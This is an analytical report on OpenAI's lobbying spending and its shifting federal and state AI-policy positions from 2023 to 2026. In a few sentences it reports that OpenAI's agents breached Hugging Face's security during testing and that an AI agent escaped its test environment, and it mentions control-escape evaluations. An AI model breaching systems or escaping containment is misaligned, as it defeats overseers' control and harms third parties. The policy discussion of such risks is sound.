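Lobbying spending rose by 70% from 2024 to 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was nearly double that of the same months in 2025, based on a *Financial Times* total cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

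The Revolving Door Project attributes the expansion to Lehane's leadership. The timing partly supports this, though less than the yearly totals suggest. Spending rose by $80,000 in the quarter before he joined and by $140,000 in the quarter he arrived, when he did not yet run policy. It fell slightly in the quarter he took over policy, then grew slowly until the summer of 2025, when it made its largest jump, from $620,000 to $920,000. Lehane had then been in charge for about a year, and OpenAI was planning its permanent Washington office.

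OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

POGO's figures do not match the companies' own reports. A 22% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies reported $4.42 million: $1.2 million from OpenAI, $1.97 million from Anthropic and $1.25 million from Nvidia. POGO's percentage for the comparison with 2025 implies at least $4.7 million for the third quarter of that year, while the companies reported about $3.8 million. POGO has probably added the outside firms' income to the companies' expenses. If so, the $7.5 million is too high, although the growth rate may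 still be roughly right. The combined total also does not show how much of the rise came from OpenAI, so it cannot be used to extend the company's own series past June.

### Subjects and bills

OpenAI and its lobbying firms named specific bills in their 2024 filings. Ithildin found that OpenAI repeatedly cited the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. In its fourth-quarter report, OpenAI listed S.2770, a bill against deceptive AI-generated material about election candidates.

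DLA Piper also lobbied on S.2770, according to disclosures in a database run by the news organisation ProPublica. The firm listed S.3312, which would have set testing and reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, and H.R.6936, which would have made federal agencies follow NIST's guidelines on AI risk. It also listed S.2714, the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up a shared national computing resource for researchers. Several tech companies listed that bill in their filings, and Axios described it as a top contender to pass that year. A company could lobby on all of these bills without opposing regulation, since some would have brought it public money or customers and others would have imposed duties on it. The filings do not record which bills the company supported.

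By the end of 2025, OpenAI's descriptions of its lobbying had become general. Its fourth-quarter report contains no bill numbers, and under science and technology OpenAI wrote only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy". The company contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Labor Department. Two of its four lobbyists, the former Graham aides Meghan Dorn and Matt Rimkunas, also handled copyright. The subjects stayed the same in the first half of 2026.

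Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the first quarter of that year, is much more detailed than OpenAI's report for late 2025, which gives no indication that OpenAI wanted federal preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic's 16 entries under the computer industry heading include three numbered bills, the annual defence bill, a rule on exports of AI technology, and the Defense Department's purchasing and acceptable-use policies. A reader can tell from these entries that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

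The Act requires companies to list bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable". OpenAI seems to describe its lobbying in less detail than Anthropic does. Its lobbyists may instead have discussed AI without discussing any particular bill, but that seems less likely because POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress.

The outside firms' filings show more clearly how the subjects of OpenAI's lobbying changed. Akin Gump registered in 2023 to work on "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence", and by early 2026 its work for OpenAI also covered data centres and workforce development. Miller Strategies listed energy as an issue area when it registered in November 2024, weeks after Lehane, the new policy chief, had argued that the government should help build the energy supply AI needs. That filing matches his agenda, but it also matches the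 company's business, because OpenAI needed far more electricity for Stargate than for earlier products.

### How OpenAI compares with other companies

The 2025 totals below come from the filings, except Anthropic's, which comes from Quartz (2026), and Nvidia's and Meta's, which come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) covers the two quarters of 2025. The spring 2026 figures come from Quartz, except Nvidia's, which comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

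| Company | All of 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $920,000 | $890,000 | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1 million | $840,000 | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.4 million | $1.25 million |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.8 million | $6.5 million | $5.99 million |

Meta spent almost nine times as much as OpenAI on federal lobbying in 2025 and five times as much in spring 2026. Issue One, a political reform group, counted roughly one Meta lobbyist for every six members of Congress, or about 90 people, while OpenAI listed four in-house lobbyists. That comparison exaggerates the gap if Issue One's count includes lobbyists at Meta's outside firms. Meta also lobbies on many subjects that hardly concern OpenAI.

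OpenAI has spent less on lobbying than Anthropic in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, an increase of 344%. OpenAI's rose by about 80% in the same period. Smaller groups also spent more, including the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, which went from $123,000 to $420,000.

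Anthropic had no equivalent of Chris Lehane and its lobbying spending grew faster than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's increased spending is weak evidence that he in particular changed the company. A better explanation for much of the increase is that federal decisions began to affect what these companies could sell. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, which forced it to take models offline. The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Any company in that position would want more people in Washington, whatever it thought about regulation.

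Spending totals also do not show a company's aims. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The Revolving Door Project similarly describes OpenAI's $1.02 million as spent to "stymie regulation". POGO notes, however, that the companies' views differ and that some want more oversight. The report lists the subjects OpenAI lobbied on but not the positions it took, so critics need other evidence to show that it lobbied against regulation.

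Larger, industry-wide totals should be read as carefully as POGO's. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 tech companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, but the original analysis, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), included the companies' trade associations in that sum.

### Lobbying as a share of revenue

OpenAI reported spending $1.02 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $5.7 billion, according to the market research company PitchBook (2026), so it spent about 18 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue.

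Costs may be a better basis for comparison than revenue, since OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion that quarter. PitchBook estimates that the company spent $2.22 for each dollar it earned, which puts its costs at about $12.7 billion. By that estimate, lobbying was about 0.008% of costs.

These percentages show that OpenAI can easily afford its lobbying, which could still have a large effect. Lobbying mostly consists of people's time, which is cheap compared with computing power. OpenAI's congressional job paid up to $280,000 a year before equity, or $70,000 a quarter. At that rate, $1 million would cover 14 such salaries for three months. If one of those employees persuaded Congress to change a single clause on copyright or data centres, the company might save many times that amount.

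### What the filings leave out

State lobbying is the largest gap in the federal filings that outsiders can measure. The Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI paid a California firm, DeVeau Burr Group, $107,750 in 2024 and $151,250 in 2025. In New York it paid Bolton-St. Johns $137,500 in 2025 and reported another $2,019 of its own spending. It also hired a firm in Illinois.

The Texas figures are much higher. State disclosures there give ranges instead of exact sums, and OpenAI spent between about $899,000 and $1.69 million on lobbying in 2025 and 2026. Former chiefs of staff to Governor Greg Abbott founded or co-founded all three firms it hired. The first Stargate data centre is in Texas, which may explain some of the spending. Even the low estimate is more than OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in most quarters.

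Much of the department's work also falls outside the Act's definition of a lobbying contact, which excludes public speeches, articles, advertisements and replies to official requests for public comments. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals on sharing the benefits of AI and managing its risks. Publishing such a paper is not lobbying under the Act, but a lobbyist who hands it to a senator while discussing a bill is making a lobbying contact. The staff who look for friendly community groups may never speak to a federal official.

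The list of lobbyists is also incomplete. OpenAI named four people for late 2025, and neither Lehane nor Altman was among them. Under the 20% rule, a senior executive can meet legislators or White House staff and stay off the list if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time. The public record of who lobbies for OpenAI may therefore omit the people with the most access to officials.

Campaign money is reported separately from lobbying. Quartz put the AI industry's commitments to super PACs ahead of the 2026 midterm elections at $265 million or more, far more than any figure in the lobbying reports. Ballot measures also have their own filings. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that California requires for campaign spending through limited liability companies, lists Ann O'Leary, the vice president of global policy, as the contact.

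### Altman's "massive lobbying campaign"

In June 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had run no "massive lobbying campaign". The federal reports available at the time mostly support him. In the latest quarter they covered, OpenAI spent $1.02 million on lobbying, which was a seventh of what Meta spent, less than Anthropic spent, and a tiny part of OpenAI's budget.

But Altman was speaking near the end of OpenAI's most expensive quarter for federal lobbying, when it spent nearly twice as much as a year before. The company also had lobbyists in at least four states and a policy team that had referred to running "campaigns" in a job advertisement. His remark is fair if he meant registered federal lobbying, but if he meant everything OpenAI does to influence lawmakers, nobody outside the company can check it. No public record adds up the state contracts, the advertising, the ballot spending and the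 time of executives who are not registered as lobbyists.

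## What OpenAI has asked of the federal government, 2023 to 2026

Lobbying reports list subjects but not positions, so the best evidence of what OpenAI wanted from Washington is its leaders' public statements to Congress and the White House. In 2023 they asked for a licensing regime, and in 2025 for voluntary testing and protection from state laws. Since June 2026 they have asked for mandatory testing, though by an office with no power to stop a release. By November they were also proposing limits on how capable AI should become.

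### Altman's 2023 proposal for licences

Altman proposed licensing for AI to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman said he would first create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

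At the hearing, Altman also asked for "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

OpenAI has not since proposed a stronger federal control than the one Altman outlined to senators. A model that failed a test would have stayed off the market, and a developer that ignored the agency could have lost its right to build such models. But Altman was answering a question in a few sentences, and he did not say where the threshold would lie. He was even vaguer on liability, saying that the technology needed a new framework in which toolmakers and users would both bear responsibility.

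Licences tend to favour companies that can afford to apply for them, and OpenAI led the market at the time. The threshold would have reduced that advantage, since a start-up below it would not have needed a licence.

The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* went beyond the testimony. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The essay suggested that governments could set up a joint project for the leading developers, or that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth in frontier AI capability, with a new organisation to back the agreement. It also predicted that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2026, Altman and Brockman, two of its three authors, returned to the idea of a limit.

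### The March 2025 submission

OpenAI's next requests were more modest. In July 2024 it endorsed a Senate bill that would have made the AI Safety Institute, a new testing office in the Commerce Department, permanent. *AI in America*, an economic plan OpenAI published in January 2025, called for domestic national security evaluations and a US-led international coalition to work towards shared safety standards.

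On 13 March 2025 OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas on the AI Action Plan, the new Trump administration's strategy for the technology. Its central proposal was that companies could volunteer to let the federal government test their frontier models. They would deal with one office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a rebuilt AI Safety Institute, instead of several agencies. In return they would get liability protection and preemption of state laws on the security of frontier models. Companies that declined would not get these benefits but would face no other penalty.

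OpenAI argued that complying with hundreds of different state bills would slow American companies down and help Chinese ones. The bargain also offered something to the federal government, which had no general power to make developers submit their models for testing and might have seen more of them this way. But the exchange was uneven, because states would have lost the power to enforce safety rules and OpenAI would not have had to fix anything the testers found.

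The submission covered much more than safety:

- **Copyright.** OpenAI wanted the government to defend fair use, the rule in US law that allows some use of copyrighted works without permission. OpenAI trains its models on such works, and newspapers and authors were suing it over this. It warned that if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".
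- **Energy.** It wanted new transmission lines, federal support for investment, and special zones where data centres and power plants would get permits faster.
- **China.** It wanted export rules that would keep advanced American technology out of China while encouraging other countries to build on American AI.
- **Government use.** It wanted federal agencies to be able to buy and use AI tools more quickly.

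OpenAI justified nearly all of these requests by citing competition with China. Two years earlier, Altman had mostly cited the danger of the models.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centres and called for CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI funding. It did not offer developers liability protection or make any recommendation on copyright.

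### Altman's reversal and the moratorium

Altman publicly dropped his licensing proposal on 8 May 2025, almost exactly two years after making it. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead in the technology. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called this a striking reversal, because a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023. He still wanted some rules, and Fortune (2025) quoted his call for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

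The hearing was not the start of the change, since the March submission had already made testing voluntary.

Later that month House Republicans offered AI companies more than OpenAI had requested. Their budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. OpenAI had asked the federal government to preempt state laws on one subject, frontier model security, and had offered access to its models in exchange. The House bill covered far more subjects, including chatbots and automated hiring, and required nothing from developers.

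In the Senate, the bill's supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and a late attempt to shorten it to five years failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians' voices from AI copies, then moved to strike the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

After the vote, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill late in 2025, but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. OpenAI still needed Congress to pass the kind of preemption it wanted, and because the earlier vote had gone so heavily against preemption, it also needed to offer something in return.

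### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI made its offer in a nine-page plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June 2026. Altman was in Washington that week to meet congressional leaders from both parties. Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had just released their own draft, the Great American AI Act.

OpenAI proposed that Congress start from the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and add a federal testing office to them. For the release of a new frontier model, the plan would work roughly as follows:

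1. The developer evaluates the model for severe risks. These include helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, escaping human control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
2. The developer adds safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.
3. CAISI evaluates the model and its safeguards before the public release, within a time limit set by law.
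4. CAISI recommends changes but cannot approve or block the release.
5. The developer decides whether to go ahead, and it publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.
6. If CAISI misses the deadline, for instance because it has too few staff, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, secure the weights of unreleased models against theft, and protect employees who raise concerns. An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework and the law.

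Besides audits, which examine whether a company follows its rules, the plan includes what OpenAI calls independent technical assessments, which measure what the company's AI can do. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out these assessments periodically, including on models that a company uses only internally. This would fill a gap, because a lab can use a powerful model to speed up its own research for months before releasing it, and the government would learn of this too late from a test tied to the release.

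OpenAI wanted Congress to first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire experts quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. The mandatory evaluations would start only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

OpenAI changed its position on liability almost completely. In March 2025 it asked for protection for companies that volunteered for testing. But in the blueprint it wanted developers to remain responsible for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbors". That wording still allows it to support narrower protections.

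The plan still called for Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework covered the same risks. States would keep their powers over subjects such as youth protection, electricity and the environment.

OpenAI also kept some of its 2025 agenda, including stronger export controls and more federal support for computing and energy. It also wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That rule could keep many Chinese models off government devices, but it would also affect American developers. A company that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might be unable to sell it to the government until someone had evaluated it. This gives the company a reason to cooperate even though CAISI cannot stop the release.

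### How critics judged the blueprint

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, published the most detailed critique, which examined what each provision of the blueprint would need in order to work.

Its main worry was that Congress might preempt state laws before the federal system could function. Congress can preempt them with one clause, but CAISI would need years to develop tests, recruit staff and certify assessors.

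OpenAI's blueprint addresses this by making preemption conditional on a comprehensive framework being "in place". But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is testing models, and the two might be several years apart. A bill could settle the matter by, for example, keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations, but the blueprint contains no such trigger.

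The Institute also objected that the most important terms have no agreed meaning. "Severe risk" determines what companies must evaluate and when the whistleblower and liability provisions apply, but OpenAI did not define it. OpenAI also left CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with help from the companies CAISI would measure. As a warning, the Institute cited a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents count.

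The third objection was that the plan might not bind anyone. CAISI cannot block a release, and a developer can go ahead if CAISI is late, so the agency's budget limits how strong the evaluation can be. The Institute thought the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to wait for a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs. It regarded liability for severe harms as the part of the plan that could give force to all the other duties, but OpenAI had stated it as a principle and left others to set the legal standard.

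Eight days after the blueprint, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic published a stronger plan, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the plan, the government could block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened, according to a summary by Institute for Security and Technology staff. Altman had proposed something close to this in 2023. OpenAI chose not to give CAISI such a power, although Anthropic was willing to give it to the government.

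Reasonable arguments support OpenAI's choice. Tests for the worst risks are still immature, and an agency with a veto could hold back a useful model because of a bad test or political pressure. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI the next month, said the plan "seems reasonable". He thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. The counterargument is that publicity and lawsuits work only after the public has been exposed to a dangerous model, which may be too late for a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

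In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the document highly reasonable and much better than expected. He could imagine supporting a deal of this kind if the details were good. But he thought fines of a million dollars, or even a billion, would not be enough on their own to make a frontier developer comply, and he feared that the administration would enforce the law selectively or not at all. He also worried that Congress would weaken the states' already weak rules and never return to the subject, while preemption kept the states from acting.

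Awkwardly for OpenAI, the blueprint proposes as federal law most of the safeguards in SB 1047, the California bill that the company opposed in 2024. The bill called for outside audits, incident reports, safety protocols before deployment, whistleblower protections and public computing for researchers. Tech Policy Press compared it with *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's April 2026 paper. The article allows that OpenAI may have objected more to a state making the rules than to the rules themselves. The blueprint fits that reading fairly well, but the reading does not explain why OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal system only months after SB 1047 failed.

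### The voluntary testing order of the same week

The day before the blueprint came out, President Trump issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

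| | Executive order | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Timing | Access up to 30 days before release | Evaluation before release, with a deadline set by law |
| Testing | Partly classified | By CAISI, a civilian office, with classified support |
| Formal power to block | None | None |

In these documents, OpenAI called for more regulation than the president did, but within weeks the administration went further than either one. It put export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

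Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that rapid competition between labs had driven much of AI's progress.

Ball had warned of this at the start of June, when he said that classified testing could become a permit system in all but name. The blueprint would have given OpenAI some protection through a published process, a deadline and a clear statement that the developer decides. But Mowshowitz doubted that such rules would hold in an emergency. He argued that if a test result were alarming enough, national security officials would act with or without specific authority, and the labs would cooperate.

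OpenAI's public response was mild. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published on 15 July, Lehane called it understandable that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework. He wanted a consistent and repeatable process, and noted that the administration hoped to have one for cyber risks by early August. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

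Lehane also wrote in the July essay that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better. He called the Obernolte–Trahan draft a productive step and said many of its provisions deserved support. The draft included its own preemption measures, so OpenAI now had a bill in Congress that could deliver the exchange it wanted.

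### The essay of 9 September

Eight weeks later, Lehane wrote more urgently. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. OpenAI expected to support any bill that materially raised safety standards, even if the company would have written it differently.

The federal requests mostly followed the blueprint, but one about monitoring was new. Lehane wanted the law to require developers to watch for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its users or makers did not intend, and to demonstrate that their safeguards work. He also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face's security in this way in July.

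In the essay, Lehane mentioned "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate", a check that a model behaves as intended before more people can use it. OpenAI had imposed this check on itself for its new model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. Lehane was not asking Congress to require it of other labs. OpenAI runs the check and can change it, but it is still significant because it comes earlier than the evaluation in the blueprint, which would take place before public release.

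The biggest change was in whether rules should slow AI development. In May 2025 Altman had wanted regulation that would not slow the industry down. Lehane now wanted international rules on when developers must slow down or halt their work, even if models' capabilities improved more slowly as a result. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it had done so before.

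Under OpenAI's promise to slow down, the company itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable. Government rules would be harder for it to abandon, but Lehane did not propose where the limits should lie or who should enforce them. The essay is a real change in what OpenAI was willing to ask for in public, though it is much less specific than the blueprint.

Lehane did not mention preemption, but he cited the blueprint, which includes it, and wrote that Congress could eventually codify the standards the states had agreed on. The omission looks more like a change of emphasis than a decision to drop preemption. He also endorsed a California bill to set up a system of independent AI assessors, though in July he had wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He repeated that OpenAI would prefer federal rules for the assessors.

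On 21 September, OpenAI extended the same ideas internationally in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents and a mechanism to keep national and international standards compatible. Days before Altman briefed the UN Security Council, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the company wanted the US to lead this work.

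### Speed limits and the November proposals

Two days before the midterm elections of 3 November, Lehane told Axios what OpenAI would ask of the next Congress. He and his team had been collecting proposals since August. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they planned to start lobbying for them in the weeks between the election and the swearing-in of new members in January.

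The main safety proposal was "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards that would let people keep control of the most powerful systems. Lehane promised that OpenAI would "talk more and more" about the concept, and VandeHei and Allen expected a more aggressive push in Congress. At that point, though, it was mostly a slogan, because OpenAI had not announced a numerical limit, an enforcement body or a penalty.

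Lehane told Axios that AI would be "*the* issue in 2028" and that presidential candidates would need to offer more than "AI bad". The next day, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a memo in which he set five tests on AI for that election. He warned that support for a moratorium on data centres "could well be the 2028 version" of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

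Several Democrats who voted for the Iraq war had to defend that vote in later presidential primaries, and it hurt Hillary Clinton in 2008. Lehane seems to have meant that supporting a moratorium might likewise look safe now and become a burden later. But he is an executive at OpenAI, which needs data centres and whose president had helped pay for a super PAC that attacks candidates over AI policy, so a candidate might reasonably hear the comparison as a warning as well as historical advice.

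Altman and Brockman published a more concrete plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They began by giving the same reason for building AI and for limiting it, that people should stay in control. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment.

Constantin (2026) describes the two principles behind the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The labs would agree to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would also have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

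As a shared measure, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Labs can calculate the number cheaply and compare it across models if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

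A perplexity score does not show by itself how a model compares with a person at running a company or attacking a network, so someone would still have to decide how low a score to allow. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful actions and can make them more capable without improving their perplexity.

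Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules. They did offer some evidence that they were serious. In September OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, which the company said came "at a real competitive cost". They argued that shared rules are necessary because a cautious lab will otherwise fall behind.

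Like a licensing regime, the proposal requires a developer to prove something before going further. But the agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have examined the proof and could have refused permission. Under the 2026 plan, the labs would agree on the limits among themselves, and the government's role is unclear. Lehane's speed limits are supposed to be mandatory and to go through Congress. By early December, OpenAI had not explained how the plan and the speed limits would fit together.

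### Jobs, data centres and the wider agenda

Safety took up a smaller share of OpenAI's federal requests as the company grew. On 3 June, the day it announced the blueprint, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that also covers youth safety, schools, jobs, deepfakes, data centres and energy. OpenAI wanted federal and state money for worker training and regional AI centres. It said it would also work on larger changes, including benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, tax changes, and public wealth funds that would give citizens a share of AI profits.

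OpenAI had already raised the subject of jobs in 2018, when Clark asked Congress for more retraining, but data centres were a new subject. In March 2025 the company mainly wanted the government to speed up permits and power lines for them. By June 2026 it was promising to pay its own way so that its operations would not raise other people's electricity bills, and it supported rules that would make all data centres cover the extra costs they create.

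By November OpenAI was offering agreements to host communities and planning state legislation that would give residents a say in how companies build these projects. It also wanted to call the sites "AI compute campuses", which VandeHei and Allen describe as an intentionally provocative rebranding. Unlike the new name, some of the commitments would cost OpenAI money and could help people living near its sites.

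Copyright, by contrast, had been one of OpenAI's most contentious requests in March 2025, but the company's agenda of June 2026 contains nothing on fair use or training data. On creative work, the agenda mainly covers deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and the protection of people's voices and likenesses. OpenAI described the list as incomplete, and its lobbyists were still reporting copyright as a subject in the first half of 2026, so the company had evidently not lost interest in the request.

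### The positions side by side

The table lists OpenAI's main public requests. The entries for May 2023 include the essay on superintelligence, and those for November 2026 combine Lehane's speed limits with Altman and Brockman's plan. A dash means OpenAI made no prominent request on the issue.

| Issue | May 2023 | March–May 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
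| Licence | Yes, from a new agency | No; approval before release would be "disastrous" | No | – | – |
| Testing | Required before release | Voluntary | Required before release, once CAISI is ready | Required by national law | Proof of safeguards at each threshold |
| Power to block | Yes | No | No; release allowed if CAISI is late | Common rules on when to stop; no enforcer named | No enforcer named |
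| Preemption | – | Yes, for companies that volunteer | Yes, once a federal framework is in place | – | – |
| Liability | New framework, details open | Protection for companies that volunteer | No blanket protection | – | – |
| Audits | Yes, independent | – | Yes, every year | Yes, independent assessments | – |
| Slowing down | Possible yearly limit on capability growth | Rules should not slow the industry | Democratic governments should decide the pace | Yes, if safeguards fall short | Yes, through "speed limits" and shared thresholds |

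OpenAI's support for regulation weakened sharply between 2023 and 2025, then recovered on testing, audits and slowing down. The exception is the power to block a release, which Altman supported in 2023 but OpenAI has not clearly offered to any government agency since. Preemption became a central request only in 2025, later than critics sometimes imply.

OpenAI has most consistently asked the federal government to measure and test the most capable AI. In 2018 Clark wanted NIST to track AI progress. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that would use tests. The March 2025 submission proposed voluntary testing through the Commerce Department, and the blueprint would give the work to CAISI, which is part of NIST. OpenAI has changed its position on whether companies must take part and what happens when a model does badly.

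## How the staff works on state legislatures and governors

Congress has not enacted any of OpenAI's federal proposals, so the frontier safety laws that bind the company in the US come from California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI opposed the first serious attempt at such a law, in California in 2024. Two years later, its staff were asking states to pass more such laws, provided they were consistent with each other.

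| Bill | Main contents | OpenAI's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Duty of reasonable care, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Opposed it | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Asked to comply through federal or EU commitments; later supported the law | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
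| RAISE Act, New York | Audits at first; in the end close to SB 53 | Praised the governor's rewrite | Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Protection from liability for catastrophes | Backed it | Lawmakers passed SB 315 instead |
| SB 315, Illinois | Close to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | Endorsed it | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

### SB 1047 and the case for leaving safety to Washington

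Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their AI systems, take "reasonable care" to keep them from causing a catastrophe, and give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Developers that failed to meet these requirements would have risked lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would also have required third-party audits starting in 2028.

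The requirement to take reasonable care was probably the most demanding part. Under this standard, the usual test for negligence, a court asks how a sensible company would have acted in the same position. A developer could not pass that test just by writing a safety plan and following it, because a court might find the plan itself careless.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, with a copy to Governor Newsom. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed it. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the worst risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, are matters of national security. He said that federal agencies had the expertise to manage these risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small pool of specialists. Kwon also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that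 SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He thought states should legislate on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants.

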